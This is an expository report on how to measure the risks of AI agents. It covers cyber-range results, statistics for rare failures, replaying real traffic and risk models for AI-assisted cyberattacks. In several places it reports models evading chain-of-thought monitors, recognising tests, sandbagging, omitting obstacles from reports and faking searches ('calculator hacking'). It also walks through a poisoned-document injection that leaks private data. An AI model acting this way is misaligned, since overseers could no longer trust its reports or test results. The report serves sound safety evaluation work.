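The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

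The range lacked much of what protects a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that this network had automated defences but no security team watching, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly that of an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

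Even so, a success is strong evidence that the model can do at least this much, and AISI treats it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A failure is weaker evidence of what the model can't do, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. AISI has also found elsewhere that raising the limit on computing power changes the capability it measures.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI expected it to last much longer as a test. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range called The Last Ones, and AISI recorded success in only three of its ten attempts. Two models now solve Zero Energy every time, so its success rate can no longer show improvement, though time and cost still can. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI also underestimated how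 fast models would improve. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then outpaced the revised trend.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes harder tests that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite".

For a firm that deploys an agent, the range results are mainly relevant to the number and skill of the attackers it should expect, and they provide little evidence about the agent's own mistakes. If a skilled intrusion needs only $168 of computing, many more people can afford to attempt one. The safeguards on public models should stop some of them, but the range did not measure how many.

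### When a model recognises the test

Applying the results of any of these tests to real use assumes that the model behaves in much the same way in both, which is doubtful if it can tell a test from real use. AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent isolated, and took some precautions to stop it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

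Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) highlights two findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so. If so, counting the times a model mentions a test will understate how often it recognises one.

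The size of the resulting error depends on how differently the model behaves. Let a be the share of test cases that it recognises, m₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and m₂ its rate when it believes the situation is real:

measured rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of the cases it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate of bad behaviour is 1%, a tenth of the true figure. If it behaves the same either way, recognising tests doesn't affect the measured rate. Testers directly observe only the measured rate, so they have to estimate how often the model recognises tests and how its behaviour changes when it does.

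This problem affects some results more than others. Zero Energy is hardly affected, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. A failure on the same range is harder to interpret, because the model might be deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. Ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two customers with similar names, are probably little affected, because a model can't avoid an error it doesn't notice. Good behaviour is the least reliable evidence, particularly when a model refuses a harmful request or stays within its permissions. Bad behaviour is more informative, but a model that has recognised a simulation may do something it would avoid if real people could be harmed.

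GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz sees this as a step backwards because he thinks such tests grow more misleading over time. He may be right, but the scores can't confirm it, because they would be the same if the model's extra awareness had no effect on its behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles from its reports, so its awareness did not hide every fault.

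Testers have several partial solutions. One is to make tests look more like real work. The competition's coding scenarios drew on real coding sessions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation of deployment based on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. The same card covers checks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about the test or the grader, and tests by AISI and another outside evaluator, Apollo Research. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Apollo Research has urged NIST to speed up work on evaluation awareness in agents, which suggests that evaluators still consider the problem unsolved.

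Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the reasoning is informative, and the GPT-6.2 results make that less certain. Simulations based on real traffic look more promising for a single deployment, because a firm could replay its own agent's past work with the tools disconnected and count the errors. This would give error rates for the agent's normal work, but it would include few or no examples of the rare situations that could cause the largest losses.

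## How much testing can prove about rare harms

A firm could replay thousands of its agent's past tasks without seeing a serious failure, yet the agent's true failure rate might still be too high for the job. Simple arithmetic gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a series of tests with no serious failures, and for rare harms that rate is often higher than people expect.

### When every run is clean

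Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean series would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three". *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for small trials of new treatments. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulation uses the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had.

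If an agent completed all 130 runs of the airline test by Rabanser and colleagues (26 tasks, five times each) without a serious violation, the upper limit on its rate of serious violations would be about 3/130, or 2.3%. At that rate, the database agent, which makes 40,000 deletions a year, could delete the wrong record about 900 times a year. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

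Not every firm needs such a low rate. At one failure in a million, the database agent would delete the wrong record about once in 25 years. At the same rate, a company that handles a billion requests a day would have 1,000 failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, at scale, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

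The upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. After 130 clean runs, the true rate could be 2% or one in a billion. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the same point in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*.

A clean series is also hard to achieve. To show that the database agent picks the wrong record less than once in 2,000 deletions, the firm needs 6,000 clean runs. An agent whose true rate was exactly one in 2,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing, and one that was ten times better would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A failure doesn't have to end the test, but the firm then needs more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI controllers, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

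### Why repeated tasks count for less

The 2.3% limit assumes 130 independent runs, but repeating 26 tasks five times doesn't provide them. Suppose a firm's agent always mishandles one kind of request, such as a change to a joint account, and one in 20 requests the firm receives is of that kind. A test with 130 separately chosen tasks has only about a 0.1% chance (0.95¹³⁰) of including no such request. With 26 tasks, the chance is 26% (0.95²⁶), and repeating them doesn't reduce it.

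Statisticians make a rough correction for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

effective runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how similar the results of runs on the same task are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 130 runs count as about 43 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. With ρ = 1, they count as 26, and the limit is about 11%. Every result in a clean test is the same, so the test can't be used to estimate ρ, and the cautious choice is to count tasks rather than runs.

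Tests still need to repeat each request, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74%. A test needs many different tasks to find the requests an agent handles badly, and many runs of each task to find rare bad answers to requests it usually handles well.

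Test runs could be even less independent if the model recognises that it is being tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that adopts one strategy for every test it detects. Thousands of runs with no observed harm would then mostly be evidence about that one strategy.

### Small errors over long tasks

So far a run has counted as one event, but an agent's task may involve hundreds of tool calls. If each step independently goes wrong with probability e, the chance of at least one error in k steps is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ, as with an attacker's repeated attempts:

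| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would make a mistake in almost two thirds of its 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of those tasks without a mistake, it would need an error rate of about one step in 10,000.

This calculation is often too pessimistic, because agents can notice and repair errors. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they matter, the error rate e in the formula becomes e(1 − r). With a 1% error rate and 90% of errors repaired, the share of 100-step tasks that end badly falls from 63% to 9.5%. But some actions are irreversible, and an agent has to notice an error before it can fix it. In the tests by Xu and colleagues described earlier, agents that failed because of faulty information almost never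 remarked that anything was wrong.

Errors also tend to cluster. An average error rate of 1% per step could mean that the agent gets 10% of the steps wrong in one confusing task out of ten and makes no errors in the other nine. Only about 10% of the 100-step tasks would then contain an error, instead of the 63% the formula gives. The formula can also be too optimistic if the error rate comes from short tasks and the agent becomes less accurate as a task gets longer. Testing complete tasks of realistic length avoids having to guess how errors add up.

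### What aviation software showed

Engineers of safety-critical software reached the limits of testing decades ago. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold for aircraft of one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a design meets this threshold takes three billion flight hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand.

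Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from calculations like this that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also considered running several separately written versions of a program side by side. That would help greatly if the versions failed independently, but engineers would have to show that they did, which is no easier than testing a single program to the same standard.

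Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if we start with almost no idea of a program's failure rate and then watch it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so an agent with 130 clean runs has roughly even odds of completing the next 130 without a failure, unless there is other evidence in its favour.

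This arithmetic applies to agents because it doesn't depend on how the software was built, but the discouraging conclusion applies only to some of them. An agent that handles refunds doesn't need the reliability of a flight-control system, and firms can test agents quickly. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 simulated conversations with customer-service agents took less than ten minutes. At that speed, 6,000 runs would take no more than ten hours, though three million would take up to seven months. But in these simulations, tools that change data returned made-up responses, so the tests could not reveal lasting side effects such as a deleted record.

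In other ways agents are harder to certify than aircraft software. A flight-control program receives a fairly well-understood range of inputs, and engineers can inspect its code and keep the certified version unchanged. An agent receives requests in ordinary language, nobody can tell how its model will behave by inspecting the model's billions of numerical weights, and the supplier may update the model at any time.

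### Different use and changing systems

He and colleagues write mainly about robots and self-driving cars, but their breakdown of the possible errors is just as useful for other agents. To show that a failure rate is below a target, they require:

measured rate + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < target

The system gap is the error from testing a system that behaves differently from the real one, and the environment gap is the error from testing under conditions that differ from real ones. More runs reduce only the sampling error, so even three million runs without a harmful outcome would not reduce the environment gap if the mix of requests was wrong.

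That gap can be very large even when the requests look alike. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and these probabilities also varied substantially with the prompts that the researchers assumed people would send.

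The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of requests, then repeats the calculation with wider definitions of failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6% of its answers and Gemma almost never did, so counting gibberish as a safety failure changes how the two models compare.

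A clean record also covers only the version of the agent that was tested. If the firm changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, it needs either new tests or a good reason to think the old results still apply. Behaviour can shift even when the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The typical rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because the company kept adjusting the product's instructions.

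### When copies fail together

A test of one agent gives no information about how many agents will fail at once. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents built on the same model, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. On average there is one failure a day. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around this average, is:

variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

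N is the number of agents, p is each one's chance of failure, and ρ is now the correlation between the failures of any two agents. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1 if the agents fail independently, so that ρ is 0, and about 10 if ρ is 0.1.

Even the standard deviation understates how bad the worst day could be. Suppose a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty model update, that makes all 1,000 fail together. The average would still be about one failure a day, but every agent would fail on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the failures were independent, this would essentially never happen. Each firm would measure the same 0.1% daily failure rate whether or not the agents shared this risk.

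Correlation also weakens the common safeguard of having one model check another. If each misses a dangerous action with probability p, both miss it with probability:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1% and independent errors, both models would miss one dangerous action in 10,000. With ρ = 0.5, both would miss about one in 200, so the second model would only halve the risk. A high correlation is more likely when the checker is a copy of the agent's model. Firms can estimate the correlation by giving both models the same set of known dangerous actions and counting how often both miss the same one.

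### Making rare failures common enough to count

The rule of three assumes that testers simply run the agent and wait for failures. Importance sampling is a way to learn more from each run. Researchers modify the model so that it fails much more often, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for this:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] fᵢ

For each of N responses yᵢ, fᵢ is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(yᵢ) is the probability that the original model would produce it, and q(yᵢ) is the probability that the modified model would. Suppose the modified model gives one harmful answer one time in ten, and the original gives it one time in 100,000. Each occurrence then has a weight, p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ), of 1/10,000. If 50 out of 500 responses contain that answer, the estimated rate for the original model is 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000.

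Angell and colleagues made their modified models by adjusting the target model's internal activity in a direction associated with unsafe answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to make the event more likely. They mostly studied whether a chosen word or part of a word appeared in a short text, because they could calculate reliable reference values for such events. With GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value on average. That is far too rough for comparing two similar models, but it would easily distinguish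 a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

The method depends on the modified model reproducing all the important ways the original can fail. If the database agent sometimes deletes the wrong customer because of similar names and sometimes because of an outdated list, and the modified version makes only the first mistake, the estimate will be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check on the weights can show no problem even when a whole type of failure is missing.

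Reichherzer and colleagues use a related method for models given extra training to suppress a failure. In their main example, the training taught a model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. They compare the model's word probabilities before and after this training, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. At the size of shift they chose, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. They use the probabilities of those failing answers to work out how quickly the failure rate changes with the size of the shift, then extend that trend back to the trained model to estimate its failure rate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, including rates as low as about one in 100,000. The method requires both versions of the model and assumes that the trend measured where failures are common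 continues to where they are rare.

Few firms could use these methods on their agents today, because all three need the model's weights or its full word probabilities, which suppliers of commercial models generally don't provide. The experiments covered single responses from fairly small models, but an agent's failure may depend on a long exchange with tools and users. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user, but this would bring back the environment gap.

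### Forecasting from the worst test results

A test that finds no bad answers is still informative, because some requests come closer than others to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the most dangerous requests in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst request will be in a much larger deployment.

They first estimate the probability p that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

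log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger n. For example, they can use 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest score among 90,000.

Most of these forecasts estimated how likely a model was to give a specific answer containing instructions for a dangerous substance. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers and looked for a key term, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

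The forecasts assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution and that the line they extrapolate stays straight. Attackers who adapt to the model and customers who find new uses for it break the first assumption. He et al. caution that the conditions for extreme value theory may not hold in most practical cases. Jones et al. checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking larger ones would have cost too much.

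Later work has improved one input to these forecasts. Jones and colleagues mostly relied on the probability of one fixed answer, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. Both parts came from the same set, so this did not test whether the forecasts stay accurate when the model is used differently.

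### Replaying real work

Williams and colleagues addressed the gap between test environments and real use by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing the last response and having a new model write another. They counted the misbehaviour in the new responses to forecast how often it would occur after release, then compared the forecast with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results.

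Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

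On average, the replay's forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more useful when behaviour changed, and those cases matter most to a firm deciding whether to accept an update. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate than that assumption in eight.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's internal coding agent, a language model simulated the tools' responses. Given access to the original code, past tool responses and other records, it made the new runs so realistic that another model did no better than chance at picking out the real run. This result is promising for the kind of agent that is hardest to test safely, though runs that look realistic to a model may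 still give inaccurate failure rates.

This is the clearest example so far of a forecast checked against later events. It covers how often a harm occurs but not how severe it is, and it is still subject to the rule of three. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

### Evidence from before the test

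A firm usually has some evidence about an agent before testing it, such as records from an earlier version or a design that makes some failures impossible. Bayesian statistics combines such evidence with test results. Suppose the earlier evidence is equivalent to one failure in 2,000 runs, which gives an expected rate of 0.05%. After 130 clean runs, the expected rate is 1/2,130, or 0.047%. This is far below the 2.3% limit, almost entirely because of the earlier evidence. If that evidence came from a different model or a different kind of customer, the firm would be relying on an estimate that the new tests had barely changed.

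Kaur calculates how much a test that finds no harmful responses should change an estimate of a model's harm rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no harmful responses, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to about 44%. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

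Kaur also shows that one more revealing test can provide more evidence than thousands of extra prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark with the 0.1% and 0.05% rates would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds that much. This is another reason to test under deliberately unusual conditions. The 90% and 10% are only illustrative, and testers would have to measure the real figures on models already known to be safe or unsafe. An attack that worked equally well on both kinds would provide no evidence, however high its success rate.

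## Risk models built from scenarios and expert judgement

Replaying an agent's past work can reveal its common failures, but a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations may never turn up. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, because they can't wait for reactor accidents to find out how often they happen. They break an accident down into smaller events, estimate the probability of each from records or expert judgement, and combine the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of this approach, and it relied on two kinds of diagram, the fault tree and the event tree.

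### A fault tree and an event tree

A fault tree starts with the outcome that people want to avoid and works backwards to its causes. For the database agent, that outcome might be the permanent loss of a customer's record. With illustrative figures, a short tree looks like this:

- A record is permanently lost (both of the following must happen)
  - The agent deletes the wrong record (either cause is enough)
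    - It confuses two similar names: 3 in 10,000 deletions
    - It works from an outdated list: 2 in 10,000 deletions
  - The backup fails to restore the record: 1 in 100

When either cause is enough and both are rare, their probabilities can simply be added. When both events must happen, the probabilities are multiplied:

(0.0003 + 0.0002) × 0.01 = 0.000005

This is one lost record in 200,000 deletions. At 40,000 deletions a year, the firm would lose a record about once every five years.

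An event tree runs the other way, from a first event to its possible consequences. The same agent deletes the wrong record 20 times a year. If staff notice 90% of these errors the same day and the backup works 99% of the time, there are four possible results:

| Staff notice the same day? | Backup works? | Result | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Record restored quickly | 17.82 |
| Yes | No | Record lost | 0.18 |
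| No | Yes | Record restored after a delay | 1.98 |
| No | No | Record lost | 0.02 |

Both trees give 0.2 lost records a year, but the event tree also shows that about two customers a year will be without their records for more than a day.

These calculations assume that the backup is equally likely to work no matter when staff notice the error. If the firm soon overwrites old backups, errors found late will be harder to repair, but the shape of the tree would not show this. If the backup fails half the time in those cases, the last row rises from 0.02 to 1, and the firm loses about 1.2 records a year instead of 0.2.

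### Why open-ended systems strain the method

Engineers can assess a power grid by listing its generators, lines and transformers and combining their failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that modern AI systems don't divide into parts in this way. Further training or a new release can also change how a model makes decisions, so they compare assessing AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

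How serious this is depends on the agent. A firm can measure how often a model confuses similar names without knowing why, and an agent with a single delete tool can cause only a limited range of accidents. An agent that can also write code and send emails may reach a bad outcome by a route that nobody put in the tree. Unlike a failed valve, it may also respond to a safeguard by trying something else.

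Where tests and records are insufficient, analysts use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for converting expert judgement into probabilities and ranges. The three main proposals for adapting these methods to AI all depend on elicitation to some extent.

### Hazards by aspect, estimates in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues focus on finding scenarios that assessors might otherwise miss. They sort the aspects of an AI system into four categories: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the access and surroundings that let it act), and the areas of life where it could do harm. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harms become possible.

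They also look for harms from both incompetence and competence. An agent might delete the wrong customer's record by mistake, or it might be capable enough to find a way around a permission check to finish its job. Ordinary accuracy tests are much better at catching mistakes than unwanted workarounds.

Next, the assessors trace a path from the system to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, a system can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a misleading document, the system later retrieves it while answering a routine query, and the text causes the system to send private data to an outsider. Assessors can trace the path forwards, as in an event tree, or start with the leaked data and work backwards, as in a fault tree.

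For each scenario, they choose broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures, because there is little past data to support anything finer. The suggested formula for likelihood is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Even with bands, the uncertainty grows quickly. If an assessor can only place each of the three probabilities between 1% and 10%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. That may be enough to rank a risk against much larger or smaller ones, but not to decide whether it falls below a limit of one in 10,000.

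The framework deliberately favours breadth over depth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the framework produces a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". A firm with one agent would have to cut the list considerably. The firm might get more use from the framework's rule that assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, which makes it easier to see what to revise when the agent changes.

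### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

The method that Murray and colleagues propose goes deeper into fewer scenarios. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario down into factors that someone could measure or estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
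6. Combine the estimates into an overall risk.

For cyberattacks, the factors multiply to give a yearly loss:

yearly loss = N × f × p × L

The expected annual loss is the product of the number of attackers (N), the number of attacks each one attempts in a year (f), the chance that an attack succeeds (p), and the damage from each success (L). If AI raised each factor by only 20%, the loss would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimated every factor by 50% would get a total about five times too high.

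Experts therefore give a range as well as a best guess, and the researchers fit a probability distribution to each answer. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, a flexible curve that always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use a version called PERT, which runs from a lowest value a to a highest value b. Its mean is:

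μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the most likely value.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions. The computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values to get one possible yearly loss, and repeats this many times. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so the simulation preserves any tendency for experts who expect more attacks to also expect more damage. The resulting spread of possible losses supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion".

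### Nine attack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure. The estimates of risk without AI came from sources such as security companies, government agencies and the police, and an outside expert reviewed each model.

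The study used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The study estimated losses at two levels of AI capability, that of the best scores in October 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench) and that of a future system that could solve every task. The first level is now well out of date. Models that break into AISI's hardest cyber range every time are probably closer to the second.

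The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because the work is demanding. With ten factors and five levels of benchmark difficulty, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. After discussing their reasons in an online workshop, the experts made a second round of estimates.

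For the other eight scenarios, the study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with AI at the October 2025 level, and rose further with AI that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. The largest proportional rise at the 2025 level was for phishing by amateurs. This is plausible because language models write persuasive emails. But neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the indicators were least relevant to this scenario.

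In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce the losses. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute the reduction partly to the model's ranges, which were often much narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI. Under the PERT formula, a most likely value of 5 with a range from 1 to 100 gives a mean of about 20. Narrowing the range to 3 to 8 while keeping the same most likely value lowers the mean to about 5, which cuts the estimated loss by about three quarters.

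### How far the experts disagreed

The nine human experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the difference arises because a probability can't exceed 1, while these quantities have no fixed upper limit. But the experts also had to judge how AI systems more capable than any they had seen would affect real crime.

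Some experts were better than others at recognising when their views were unusual. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's might be expected to give a wider range, to allow for the chance that the others are right. The researchers measured this with a correlation, where 1 would mean that an expert's ranges widened consistently with distance from the group. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A narrow range was therefore often a poor sign of agreement, though the correlation doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong. Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

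On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so in some cases the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, but there is no record of actual losses to check either group's estimates against.

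Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest relative comparisons instead, such as which defences to improve first. That is reasonable where the results are large and have a clear explanation. The two apparent reductions in risk call for more caution, because the width of the ranges may have affected even whether risk appeared to rise or fall.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

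Leading AI companies have published thresholds at which a model's abilities would require extra safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise many of these thresholds for relying on undefined words such as "meaningful" and for treating a model as either above or below them. They propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a system has crossed a threshold.

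A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Murray and colleagues' cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but they represent the steps of particular attacks, while Jackson and colleagues want to combine many kinds of evidence about attackers and defences.

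A network with two nodes is enough to show how the updating works. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, people clicked on 54% of automated, AI-written phishing messages and 12% of traditional ones. If AI wrote half of all phishing messages, the overall click rate would be:

0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 33%

If new evidence put AI's share of the messages at 80%, the click rate would rise to about 46%. The network also gives the probability of a cause from an observed effect. If AI writes half of the messages, a clicked message has an 82% chance of being AI-written (0.27 / 0.33).

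The paper's own phishing network is larger, with nodes for factors such as the quality of AI writing and the strength of email filters, and a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues use it only as an illustration and don't calculate a risk from it. They acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into the probabilities such a network needs.

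Larger networks also need many probabilities. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs a table covering eight combinations, and one with ten such causes needs a table covering 1,024. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent the cycle in which attackers respond to better filters and defenders respond to the new attacks. Even a perfect risk estimate wouldn't settle where the threshold should be, because society has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

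### What 22 experts could not settle

At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in 2026, 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance scrutinised the two approaches. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves, so a higher benchmark score doesn't translate directly into more harm.

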